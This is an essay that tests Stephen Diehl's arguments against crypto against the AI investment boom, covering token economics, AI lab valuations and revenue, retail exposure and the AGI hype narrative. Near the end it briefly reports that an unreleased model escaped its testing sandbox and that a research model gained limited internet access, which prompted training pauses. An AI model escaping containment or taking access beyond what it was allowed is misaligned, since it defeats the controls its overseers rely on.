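# Stephen Diehl on parallels between the AI boom and the crypto bubble

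## Diehl's case against crypto and the turn to AI

Stephen Diehl is a software engineer and writer who became known in 2021 and 2022 as a critic of cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people hold and trade on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a bank in charge. Since 2024 he has also written against the hype around generative AI, which produces text, code and images. Investors put large sums into crypto tokens until prices collapsed in 2022, and into AI companies soon afterwards. Diehl has written at length about both booms but rarely about the two together, so a comparison has to start from his argument against crypto and examine how much of it applies to AI.

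The Rational Reminder podcast episode *Understanding Crypto 5* introduces Diehl as a London-based engineer who works with financial technology. The earliest crypto essay on Diehl's list of his posts, from November 2019, is a technical criticism of Libra, the currency that Facebook planned to launch. Another 35 posts, with titles such as "The Tinkerbell Griftopia" and "Web3 is Bullshit", follow between February 2021 and January 2023, six of them in November 2021.

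The book *Popping the Crypto Bubble* came out in June 2022, when Bitcoin and other coins were already unstable, according to El Cronista's *Por qué las criptomonedas son una estafa y un casino*. FTX, then the second-largest crypto exchange, collapsed that November. Diehl wrote the book with two co-workers, according to Great Wall of Numbers' *Book Review*, though most people treat it as his alone. The reviewer had wanted the book to be great but ranked it last among the blockchain books reviewed on that blog, mostly because it was loosely assembled and angry. Diehl also took his case to politicians. In June 2022, eight days after an essay on countering the crypto lobby, he posted about a letter campaign aimed at the US Congress. He also co-founded a group that Bloomberg calls the Center for Emerging Technology Policy.

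### A token with no income

In *The Case Against Crypto*, a December 2021 essay that he later updated, Diehl argues that tokens fail as money and that private currencies have a bad record. His example is the American "wildcat" banks of 1837 to 1863, whose notes traded at shifting discounts to one another. He also classes tokens as unregistered securities. The argument that bears on AI is narrower and concerns where an investor's return comes from.

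Diehl's case against crypto starts with his definition of a financial asset. In *The Complete Argument Against Crypto*, published in April 2022, he described it as something non-physical whose value comes from a contract. The contract may give a claim on income, cash flows, or an underlying currency or commodity, or it may shift a risk from one party to another. A share meets this definition because its owner has a claim on a company's profits, but a speculative token gives its owner no such claim. Diehl allows that a token may well have a market price, but argues that "its fundamental value can never be anything but zero".

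Diehl then argues that if the token itself pays nothing, holders can get dollars out only by selling it. One holder's profit is therefore money that another person put in, which makes the game zero-sum before costs. Exchanges also charge fees, and miners, who run the computers that maintain the ledger of a coin such as Bitcoin, receive newly made coins and sell them. The dollars that go to exchanges and miners never return to the investors, so investors as a group lose money.

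Suppose ten people put $100 each into a token and trade it among themselves, while miners and exchanges take $100 in fees. The ten can get back at most $900 in total. If the first to sell leaves with $500, the other nine share $400 and lose about $56 each on average. If an eleventh person buys in with another $100, the earlier buyers can take out more, but the newcomer wants that $100 back too, so the group is still $100 short. In general, if buyers pay in a total of B and fees come to F, sellers receive B − F, and the group as a whole loses F however the price moves.

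If the ten instead buy shares in a company, they still spend $100 on fees, but over the same period the company pays them $200 from the profits it makes selling to customers. They then have $1,100 to divide. The group's result is D − F, where D is the amount the company pays out. All ten can finish ahead without finding a more optimistic buyer, because the extra money comes from the company's customers.

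D can be small. Shareholders in a company that never earns much are in nearly the same position as token holders, and a buyer who pays a hundred times too much for a good company also loses money. Under Diehl's test, then, a token differs from a share in kind, while good and bad shares differ only in degree. This distinction matters for AI companies because they have paying customers.

Diehl overreaches when he writes that for every winner there are guaranteed to be multiple losers. The arithmetic fixes the total payout, but not how many people win or lose. In the example, eight of the ten could leave with $110 each and the other two with $10 each. Multiple losers per winner become likely if a few early buyers hold a lot of tokens that they bought cheaply, but that is a claim about who owns the tokens, and it needs its own evidence.

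Diehl's argument about price swings is stronger. A token needs a steady price to be useful as money, but people buy it because the swings offer a chance of a large return. If the price steadied, these speculators would leave and the price would fall. Careful investors can't get ahead by studying the token either, because it has no earnings to study. Diehl thinks this leaves price manipulation as the only real edge.

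All of this concerns speculative coins such as Bitcoin, Ethereum and Dogecoin. Diehl sets aside stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value in an ordinary currency, usually one dollar, because nobody buys them hoping the price will rise. He opposes them on other grounds.

### What a bubble needs when there is no product

A bubble is a period in which prices rise far above what an asset's future income could justify, and then fall. The Chicago Fed, part of the US central bank, gives two examples in a 2025 article. Shares in the Mississippi and South Sea companies rose about tenfold within months in 1719 and 1720, then lost between 70% and 90% of their peak value. Because a token has no future income, any price for it is too high by this definition.

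Diehl attributes the prices people pay for crypto to greater-fool investing, which means buying an asset in the hope of reselling it at a higher price, regardless of the income it yields. According to Dagens Næringsliv's profile *Stephen Diehl*, he argues in the book that crypto prices depend largely on there being a still greater fool who believes the hype.

Crypto draws in the fools with a story. In *The Philosophical Argument Against Crypto*, also from April 2022, Diehl describes asking on Twitter whether anyone knew of another financial asset whose demand comes entirely from narrative. Derivatives didn't qualify because they are ultimately based on a real commodity, currency, share or benchmark. The closest match people offered was the medieval indulgence, through which the Catholic Church sold penance for sins. Diehl accepted the comparison because an indulgence's value came entirely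 from the buyer's faith. He returned to the idea in "Purely Narrative-driven Bubbles" in December 2022, three weeks after his first essay on the fall of FTX.

A token's price holds only while new money arrives at least as fast as old holders try to leave, so the story behind it must both bring in buyers and discourage sellers. Diehl describes both effects in *The Complete Argument*. Holders recruit newcomers much as members of a multilevel marketing scheme do to earn back what they paid. A culture of "hodling", crypto slang for refusing to sell, keeps existing holders from cashing out. Tokens lack the revenue from customers that can keep a company running for years after investors lose interest.

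Diehl also had a theory of why technology investors were so receptive to crypto. In "The Token Disconnect" (November 2021), he wrote that Silicon Valley had run out of large software breakthroughs and had invented the blockchain to fill the gap.

*Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates bubbles that grow out of over-optimistic forecasts, such as the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, from those in which buyers stop caring about intrinsic value, such as the Dutch tulip mania of the 1600s. Crypto as Diehl describes it is the second kind, but in July 2025 he cited the dot-com crash as a precedent for AI.

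### The defenders' replies

A common reply is that the test is too broad. A commenter on The Money Illusion's January 2023 blog post *What crypto bubble?* observed that a $100 bill has no intrinsic value either, and that most people don't call it a bubble. Gold also pays no income.

Diehl answers that a state creates demand for its currency by requiring people to pay their taxes in it. Gold has industrial buyers and a monetary role thousands of years old, and Bitcoin has neither, Diehl (2026) argues in *Crypto in 2026*. His answer on dollars is good, but his answer on gold seems weaker, because industrial demand supports only part of gold's price. The rest depends on an expectation that other people will go on wanting it. Gold's long history makes that expectation more secure, but Bitcoin's price depends on the same kind of expectation.

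A better reply is that counting dollars in and dollars out misses whatever the holder gets from using the token. Someone who pays a fee to send money abroad has lost dollars and gained a service, as with a bank transfer. In the forum thread on *Crypto in 2026* that ibobev opened, one user said that friends who work remotely as programmers take their pay in crypto because the other routes would cost them 30% to 40% in fees. Another user replied that the middlemen in crypto charge substantially more than the transfer company Wise. These anonymous anecdotes are weak evidence, but Diehl accepts that some people have a genuine use for payments that no censor can stop, such as a dissident under a hostile regime or a saver escaping capital controls aimed at the government's enemies. He thinks this justifies a narrow tool for people in extreme situations, but not the mass sale of speculative coins.

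Diehl looks right on that point. Several of crypto's defenders in the thread cite stablecoins as its practical use, but the no-income argument never included stablecoins, and their usefulness as digital dollars does not explain the price of Dogecoin.

The strongest reply denies the premise. *The Year Ahead for Markets 2026* (2025), by the crypto research firm Delphi Digital, lists real revenue and buybacks among the things that set the stronger tokens apart. In a buyback, a project spends its earnings on its own tokens, which rewards holders much as a share buyback rewards shareholders. One of the tokens on its list belongs to Hyperliquid, a crypto trading platform. For a token like that, D is no longer zero, and Diehl's "never" is too strong.

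The source of the revenue matters, though. A trading platform earns its fees from people who trade tokens, so its own token holders collect the $100 that went to the exchange in the example, while the traders as a group still get back $900. This would change if the revenue came from customers who weren't speculating, but even the industry's supporters make only modest claims about such revenue. In Fortune's *So much of crypto is not even real* (2025), an investor with more than ten years in digital assets conceded that most of crypto still isn't real, but maintained that institutions had begun to see uses for it in finance, trade and media.

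Crypto prices have not settled the argument. Bitcoin reached a record above $126,000 in October 2025 (Gokhshtein, 2025, *End of year check in*), almost three years after the essay on narrative-driven bubbles. That is hard to reconcile with Diehl's claim that every coin is on a random walk to zero. By February 2026, however, crypto prices were "plummeting" (Schwartz, 2026, *Why influential Wintermute founder Evgeny Gaevoy thinks crypto has strayed from its cypherpunk roots*). Neither move changes the bookkeeping, which limits what investors can take out as a group but can't be used to predict when they will try. Still, the 2022 essays were a poor guide to Bitcoin's price for anyone who read them as a forecast.

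### The AI essays

The technology newsletter Stratechery was already contrasting crypto with AI in the month FTX collapsed. It argued that FTX showed how a narrative could mislead people, while the latest advance in AI was a reminder that lasting narratives are "rooted in product".

Diehl came to AI as a programmer. Diehl's list of posts on the subject opens in April 2023 with "GPT-2 in One Function", about an early large language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code. Most of the 38 entries up to February 2026 are technical: how to adapt a model to a new task, how to write code for graphics chips, a nine-part series on compilers. He did not give up crypto for AI either, since Diehl's separate list of policy posts has eight on crypto from 2025. The essays on AI's merits and its hype are a small part of the output, and together with the latest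 posts they run as follows:

- 1 February 2024: *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, on whether language models understand anything.
- 4 March 2024: *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, on public distrust of the industry.
- 14 September 2024: *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most mental work, and kayfabe is the wrestling trade's word for presenting staged events as real.
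- 2 May 2025: *AI Slopocalypse 2027*, a satire of AI forecasts.
- 17 June 2025: *What is AI actually worth?*, on company valuations and the money behind them.
- 18 July 2025: *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, on what a crash might leave behind.
- 12 August 2025: *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem*.
- 16 February 2026: *Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?*, whose title pairs a model from the AI company Anthropic with a program that checks mathematical proofs.

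Diehl's writing on AI barely mentions crypto. *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart* and *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe* don't mention it, and *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst* discusses the dot-com years instead. *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* attributes distrust of AI partly to the technology industry's past decade. Crypto appears more in his satire than in his serious essays, but only as material for jokes. In *AI Slopocalypse 2027*, chatbots promote worthless tokens to one another with no humans present.

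Diehl links the two booms most plainly with a single phrase in *What is AI actually worth?*, where he writes that investors rushed into AI with the "smoking craters of crypto and the metaverse" still fresh in memory. The metaverse meant the virtual worlds that technology companies had promoted a few years earlier. His long 2026 essay on crypto covers meme coins, prediction markets and stablecoins but leaves out the AI boom.

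## Who funds the boom and who bears the losses

The phrase about smoking craters comes from *What is AI actually worth?*, where Diehl argues that professional investors had reasons to put money into AI whether or not the companies would ever earn much. He thinks some could profit even if the companies failed.

### The funding chain

The boom's funding starts with dry powder, money that investors have committed to a fund but the fund has not yet invested. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young private companies and profit by selling them later at a higher price. Their managers earn no share of profits on money they never invest, so Diehl says "sitting in cash is a non-option" for them. Crypto and the metaverse had just failed them, which left AI as the last plausible growth story. Diehl mocks this reasoning as TINA, short for "there is no alternative".

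The funds' money then covers the AI labs' losses. The labs' spending creates hype, which attracts much larger investors. Diehl names SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and the sovereign wealth funds of the Gulf states. These investors buy new shares from the lab in a later funding round, and the price they pay also sets the paper value of the older shares. A big round at a high price therefore makes the first investors' bet look good. In Diehl's account, nobody in the chain needs the lab to become profitable as long as a richer investor buys in after them.

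That last step is greater-fool investing, and Diehl's crypto essays give new token buyers the same role. He doesn't point out this resemblance, but he does link the two booms by motive, saying that investors who had lost money on one story needed another. According to *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023), venture funds did lose heavily when the Terra stablecoin and FTX collapsed in 2022. But Diehl offers no evidence that those losses pushed funds into AI, and AI's fast-growing sales might have attracted them anyway.

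Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good test of the chain because both its valuations and its revenue are known. Investors valued it at $61.5bn in March 2025, $183bn that September, $380bn in February 2026 and $965bn in May, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Sovereign funds did invest as the valuation rose. The Qatar Investment Authority joined the September round, and Singapore's GIC co-led the February one.

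So far this matches the pattern Diehl described, but some of the earlier investors kept buying. Sequoia Capital and Dragoneer both took part in the February round, then helped lead the May round at two and a half times the valuation. Investors hoping to pass the loss to someone else would be unlikely to do that. Anthropic's revenue also grew faster than its valuation. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue (current sales projected over a year) rose from $9bn at the end of 2025 to $80bn at the end of October 2026. The February valuation was about 42 times the 2025 figure, while the $1.5tn valuation at Anthropic's stock market listing in November was about 19 times the October figure. If buyers cared only about reselling, there would be no particular reason for that ratio to fall.

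OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fits Diehl's account better because it depends on the next buyer of its shares. It was valued at $852bn in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By December it was struggling to close a $20bn round at a $1.25tn valuation and had given investors more time, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, on revenue of $35bn.

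### How an early investor can win on a failure

Suppose a fund pays $10m for 10% of a startup, which values the company at $100m. Later another investor pays $200m for new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company, which is now worth $1bn on paper. The new shares dilute the fund's stake from 10% to 8%, worth $80m. The fund sells half of its stake for $40m, and then the company's value falls by 90%, back to $100m.

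| | Paid | Has at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fund | $10m | $40m in cash and 4% worth $4m | gain of $34m |
| Late investor | $200m | 20% worth $20m | loss of $180m |
| Buyer of the fund's half | $40m | 4% worth $4m | loss of $36m |

The fund has more than quadrupled its money, even though the company is worth only what it was at the beginning, and it did so only because it sold shares. Had it kept the full 8%, it would have $8m and a loss of $2m, however much the stake was worth on paper after the $200m round. Diehl's chain therefore depends on early investors being able to sell, which his essay covers only briefly. Investors in private companies have few chances to sell before the company lists on a stock exchange. Late investors also often negotiate the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company. With that right, the late investor here would take the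 whole $100m from a sale, and the fund would have only its $40m in cash.

If a token project replaces the startup and 200,000 members of the public supply the $200m at $1,000 each, the percentages don't change, and each person ends up with $100. But the fund can often sell much sooner, because tokens may trade on exchanges long before there is any product. The public buyers have nobody negotiating for them and no right to repayment. A startup can spend its $200m on engineers and servers that may one day bring in customers, while people who buy tokens on an exchange mostly pay earlier holders. Losing $900 can also hurt a small saver more than losing $180m hurts a sovereign fund.

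### What the public lost on crypto

Cornelli and fellow economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tried to estimate how many ordinary buyers lost money on crypto. Because they had no access to customers' accounts, they used data on downloads and use of more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to mid-December 2022. Almost three quarters of users had downloaded an app when Bitcoin cost more than $20,000, above its price at the end of that period. The economists then simulated users buying $100 of Bitcoin in the month they downloaded an app and in each month after. In this simulation, the median user had put in $900 and lost $431 by December 2022.

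Cornelli and colleagues also found that large holders did better than small ones. In the days after the Terra and FTX collapses, owners of more than 1,000 bitcoins cut their holdings while owners of less than one bitcoin added to theirs. The shifts were small, within about 2% of each group's holdings, but their direction was consistent with Diehl's argument.

The loss estimate depends heavily on its end date. Bitcoin never traded above $69,000 before 2023, and its October 2025 record was far higher, so every simulated buyer who held until then would have been in profit. The estimate best describes people who bought as the price rose and sold, or had to sell, in the slump. It covers only Bitcoin, not smaller coins.

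### How AI reaches ordinary savers

Diehl says little about the public's exposure to AI. *What is AI actually worth?* ends with the hope that the correction won't bring down part of the S&P 500, the index of about 500 large US companies that many people hold through funds and pensions. When the essay appeared in June 2025, the leading labs were private, and the public was invested in AI mostly through the chipmaker Nvidia and the big cloud companies.

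Since then the public has been able to buy shares directly. SpaceX, which launches rockets and rents out AI chips, raised $75bn when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3bn in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*. (Dina puts Anthropic's total above $100bn.) Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors (members of the public who invest their savings), as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

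Anthropic's offer price was $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50, which briefly put the company's value above $2tn, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). By 2 December its value had fallen to $1.4tn. Judging by those totals, people who got shares at the offer price were down about 7%, and those who bought at the open were down about 30%. Two weeks of trading is too little to judge what a company is worth, but it does show that people who buy at the open bear the loss when a first-day jump reverses.

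The listing also gave the early investors in Diehl's chain the exit they need. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that existing holders would sell some of the shares on offer and that the company would receive nothing from those sales. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. New shareholders get a claim on profits but little control, because a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

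Many more people will own AI shares without choosing them. Experts cited in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) say index funds and 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer, could soon hold Anthropic shares. This would spread any loss across many savers, so each would lose little. A saver with 2% of a pension in one company loses 1.8% of the pension if that company's shares fall by 90%. The danger is that AI shares fall together. If companies whose prices depend on AI made up 30% of an index and halved in value, everyone holding the index would lose 15% of that investment.

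### Tens of billions or trillions

Diehl calls AI a lasting industry but puts its true market value in the "tens of billions, not trillions". If investors pay 25 times yearly profit, an industry worth $50bn earns $2bn a year, and one worth $1tn earns $40bn.

Nvidia earned about $73bn on revenue of about $130bn in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, months before the essay appeared. Data centers supplied about 88% of the revenue. This one supplier's annual profit was as large as Diehl's figure for the value of the whole industry.

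Judging from his essays, Diehl would probably reply that chip sales measure what companies spend on AI, not what they get back. He describes Nvidia as selling shovels in a gold rush and as the only company making real money from AI-generated junk. In July 2025 he cited reports that Amazon was getting back perhaps 20 cents on each dollar it put into AI. The objection is fair, because if the buyers of the chips never earn a return, Nvidia's profits will shrink when they stop buying.

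The labs' accounts are a better test, since their revenue comes from people using the models. Anthropic took in $17bn in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567m, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That loss includes about $2bn of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4bn, even after deducting the cost of shares given to staff. Four such quarters would bring in about $5.6bn before tax, which at a multiple of 25 would value the company at about $140bn.

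Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104bn, but about $94bn of it came from accounting charges, mostly on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The recorded cost of those notes rises with the company's value, though no cash goes out. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6bn of cash over the same months.

OpenAI's quarter was much worse, with $10bn of revenue and an operating loss of about $13.5bn, counting stock-based pay. Its annualized revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two labs' sales aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in its revenue while OpenAI counts only its share of some, as Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter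 as its adjusted losses widen*. Together the labs lost about $14bn in three months, but that doesn't justify Diehl's estimate. Total market value is the sum of what each company's shares are worth, and a share price can't go below zero, so OpenAI's losses don't subtract from Anthropic's value.

His estimate therefore looks too low, even without Nvidia. But to justify $1.4tn at the same multiple, Anthropic would need to earn $56bn a year, about ten times its adjusted third-quarter pace. At a 25% profit margin, that would require $224bn of annual revenue, a little over three times that quarter's pace. This is conceivable for a company that grew 47% in three months, but its growth had slowed from 144% in the previous three months.

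Diehl could go further and object that Anthropic's revenue is itself just someone else's spending. He attributes most corporate AI budgets to managers who dream of replacing their staff. The revenue does come from many customers. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought in $100,000 or more over twelve months, although the five largest supplied about a quarter of the revenue. Whether those customers are getting their money's worth depends on how well the tools work.

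### Would a crash help?

A month after the valuation essay, in *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, Diehl argued that a collapse would be good for software. He compares it to the dot-com crash of 2000, which killed companies with no business model but left the internet running. The failed companies' fiber-optic lines and data centers were sold cheaply, and the internet companies that lasted built on that infrastructure. After an AI crash, he expects the server farms, open-source models and research papers to remain. Small teams could then afford to build tools for particular customers, and the industry would stop chasing AGI. Diehl doesn't make the comparison with crypto, but a token that loses its buyers leaves behind much less that others can use.

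The boom is producing a lot of equipment that others could inherit. Diehl complained that a few technology giants would spend over $300bn in 2025. For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a large further increase in capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips).

The weak point is how long the equipment stays useful. Buried cable can carry traffic for decades, while faster AI chips arrive every year or two. For illustration, an asset that loses 5% of its value each year keeps 77% of it after five years, while one that loses 30% a year keeps only 17%. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so what remains after the boom would have real value, but less than the original spending suggests, and a slow crash would reduce it further.

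The value of AI chips can change quickly. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30% to 40% within weeks, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news service 财联社 of reporting by The Information. The article attributes the fall partly to new US export controls, which left a surplus of chips in America, and partly to more expensive financing and delays in building data centers. Aging chips are therefore not the main cause. But on-demand rents for one leading chip, the B200, fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

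Small teams already have the fire sale Diehl wanted, without a crash. The head of one small company, Featherless AI, had just leased chips for three to five years at 20% below October's average rent. Cheap models are available too. The coding tool Cursor built one of its models on an open Chinese one, according to Sacra. But some of these low prices depend on the boom. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively while losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, and investors cover the difference. If a crash ended that support, small teams might pay less for chips but more for access to the best models.

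Diehl also expected the losses to fall mainly on speculators, and thought a crash would liberate the builders. Debt makes that harder to believe, because lenders would also lose money in a crash. The Bank of England has warned that debt-financed AI investment could add to risks in the financial system. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to borrow to fund their growth, according to Dina, and OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive.

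Anthropic has committed by contract to about $895bn of future spending, most of it on computing, with almost $70bn due within a year. Google owns part of Anthropic, competes with it, and has a hosting agreement with it worth at least $121bn. If Anthropic's sales fell short of expectations, the owners of the data centers it uses and their lenders would bear the losses.

Crypto lost more than $1.8tn of value in the 2022 crash, but share prices elsewhere barely reacted. Cornelli and colleagues took this as a sign that crypto had little connection to the rest of the economy, and warned that a similar shock could do far more damage if the two became intertwined. The AI boom is already tied to the wider economy through debt, pensions and construction.

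## How the story is spread

The funding chain explains why investors promoted AI, but many people with no money invested in it also kept predicting that AGI was close. In *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe* (September 2024), Diehl argues that nobody had to organize this talk, because nearly everyone who joined in gained from it.

Diehl starts from the fact that AGI has no agreed definition, so speakers can change what they mean by it and still appear to be making steady progress. He calls this "conceptual arbitrage". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made much the same argument in 2025 and gave examples. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that can create $100bn in profits, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "geniuses in a data center" making great scientific leaps. A popular but unremarkable chatbot might meet the first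 definition but not the second. If a founder says AGI is two years away without saying which definition they mean, nobody can show in two years that the founder was wrong.

Diehl then compares people in the AI boom to characters in professional wrestling. The "faces", or heroes, are founders who promise that AGI is always about eighteen months away. The "heels", or villains, are safety advocates who warn that AI could destroy humanity, and whose warnings make the technology look powerful enough to justify more investment. Officials play the authority figures, who talk about regulation but leave the industry's power intact. In his account, venture capitalists get deals from the show, the media get readers, researchers get grants by tying their work to AGI, and even critics get a platform. When a demonstration fails or a deadline passes, the cast calls the failure "learning" and the delay "responsible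 development".

Diehl also claims that the people best placed to debunk the story keep quiet because their careers depend on it. This looks too strong, because many AI researchers have expressed doubts. The AI Now Institute cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They may have been wrong, since the survey came before the advances of 2026.

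Diehl wavers on whether anyone is lying. He opens the essay by declaring that the industry leaders who talk about AGI "are not sincere". Later he calls the system "less a conscious deception" than a framework that reinforces itself, denies that there is a coordinated plot, and compares some participants to die-hard fans who believe every word. So he makes a strong claim, that the leaders don't believe what they say, and a weaker one, that telling the AGI story brings money and attention whether or not the teller believes it. The weaker claim is easier to accept, but it makes kayfabe a poor comparison, because wrestlers know who is going to win.

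### Consultants and prophets

In *What is AI actually worth?*, Diehl says that management consultants also spread the story. They sell AI to executives who are anxious about falling behind and don't understand the technology. He thinks the main function of their "transformation" plans is to secure the consultants' next contract. If the project fails, the executives can say that they followed expert advice. None of this requires anyone to believe in AGI. Diehl's account of these incentives is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it and names no firm or contract.

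Diehl says that forecasters in the San Francisco Bay Area also spread the story, and he describes them as a religious movement that expects a "Machine God" by 2027. He thinks people in the industry role-play an imminent breakthrough either because they have an incentive to believe in it or because the belief offers an escape from an insecure life. In *AI Slopocalypse 2027*, his parody of such forecasts, the narrators admit that their ideology "coincidentally, pays our bills".

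Diehl quotes a long passage about a future AI that might punish people who gave too little money to prevent disaster, and he calls this kind of thinking the movement's intellectual backbone. The passage comes from a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, later known as Roko's basilisk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, condemned and deleted the post. The post is a poor guide to what most of these forecasters believe, and a forecaster's psychology doesn't determine whether a forecast of AGI by 2027 is right.

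### Crypto's promoters

Diehl describes crypto and AI promoters in similar terms, though he doesn't compare them himself. He uses the word eschatology, meaning beliefs about the end of the world, for both. He wrote in *The Dark Eschatology of Crypto Ideologues* (March 2024) that crypto believers expected the financial order to collapse and saw their coins as arks that would carry them through the flood. The AI believers he describes await a "digital rapture" that will solve every problem for the worthy.

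The resemblance may come more from Silicon Valley than from anything bubbles have in common. In *Conjuring the End*, Schwarz (2025) finds stories of doom and renewal among prominent technology leaders generally. The AI and crypto movements also overlapped. Crooked Timber's *The Agar Plate of Cryptocurrency* describes a utilitarian strand of crypto whose followers meant to get rich from tokens and spend the money on causes such as friendly AGI and reducing existential risk.

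Contempt for doubters is better documented for crypto than for AI. In *The Legacy of Web3* (October 2024), Diehl recalls promoters telling skeptics to "have fun staying poor" and saying that they "didn't understand the technology". (Web3 was the industry's name for an internet rebuilt around tokens.) His only evidence for AI is the forecasters' private vocabulary, which he says marks them out as an enlightened few. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that executives at several leading labs said the public's negative opinions surprised them, which sounds more like inattention than scorn.

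A larger difference is that in AI's story the product itself may cause the disaster. In crypto's, disaster strikes the rival system of banks and the dollar, and buying the product saves the customer. Crypto promoters had no equivalent of an AI executive's warning that the company's own work could kill everyone.

The promoters also make money differently. Suppose a crypto influencer buys a million tokens at one cent each, praises them online, and sells them at five cents to people who read the praise. The influencer makes $40,000, all of it from the audience. Diehl says that crypto's evangelists and early adopters stood to gain most from wider adoption, and this is the simplest way they could. An AI consultant earns a fee and a journalist earns a salary, and neither has to resell anything to the audience at a profit. Founders and staff at AI labs do own shares, but before the 2026 listings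 their online followers mostly couldn't buy them.

In *The Legacy of Web3*, Diehl goes much further and blames crypto culture for radicalizing young men toward Donald Trump. He shows that the two movements used similar language, but this doesn't establish that one led to the other. He accuses AI's leading figures of anti-democratic views, but doesn't claim that AI hype recruited a mass following in this way.

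### How much of the AI backlash comes from crypto

Diehl connects crypto to AI directly in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* (March 2024), but only in one sentence. Diehl writes that a decade of broken promises had used up the public's trust before AI arrived. The examples include crypto, which promised financial freedom and turned into "speculative bubbles rife with scams", as well as social media, the metaverse, the gig economy, the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos and the office-rental company WeWork.

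In most of the essay, Diehl blames the AI industry. He objects to leaders who talk about replacing humanity with machines or who disdain democracy, and to promises of "building god". He complains that companies trained models on artists' and writers' work without permission and then offered to automate their jobs. He also cites environmental damage, disinformation, unreliable answers and the signs of a financial bubble. He criticizes the backlash too, writing that social media rewards the harshest opinion and that the critics seldom say what law they want. His suggestions include fines for training on unlicensed work, audits of training data and a tax on automation that displaces workers.

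Polls support the general claim of distrust. In a February 2026 survey, about six in ten Americans lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest. Americans interviewed by the polling company YouGov wanted AI to earn trust "through proof rather than hype", perhaps because hype had disappointed them before.

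The timing fits crypto less well. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. FTX had collapsed a month before the second reading, so crypto's crash had barely changed the share by then. It jumped to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and was 52% again in June 2026.

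The total held steady, but concern rose among young adults, the group that Diehl thinks crypto hurt most. Among adults under 30, it fell slightly to 39% in 2024 and then climbed to 55% in 2026, long after the 2022 crash. Over the same two years, the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Fear for their jobs seems to explain young people's growing concern better than memories of the crash do. Pew stresses jobs in its analysis and doesn't mention crypto, while Axios lists jobs, electricity bills, inequality and the environment.

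People also don't seem to distrust AI for failing to materialize. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority thought it was developing faster than they had expected. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that by October 64% thought it was developing too fast, which people don't usually say about a technology they consider another empty promise.

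Diehl could answer that a public with more trust in the industry would have reacted more calmly to ChatGPT, and these polls can't rule that out. A better test would be to survey people who lost money on crypto and otherwise similar people who never bought any, and compare their views on AI.

### Testing the charge of insincerity

Some of the AI labs' actions in 2026 are hard to explain if their leaders were only performing. OpenAI twice paused work on its models, although pausing loses a company time against its rivals. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training work in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment used for testing. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September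 to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Diehl had already addressed this in his essay, where he said that the industry relabels delays as responsibility. His parody includes a company that "responsibly" withholds a model from the public while still using it internally. But if releasing a model counts as hype and withholding it counts as theater, it can seem that nothing could count against his argument.

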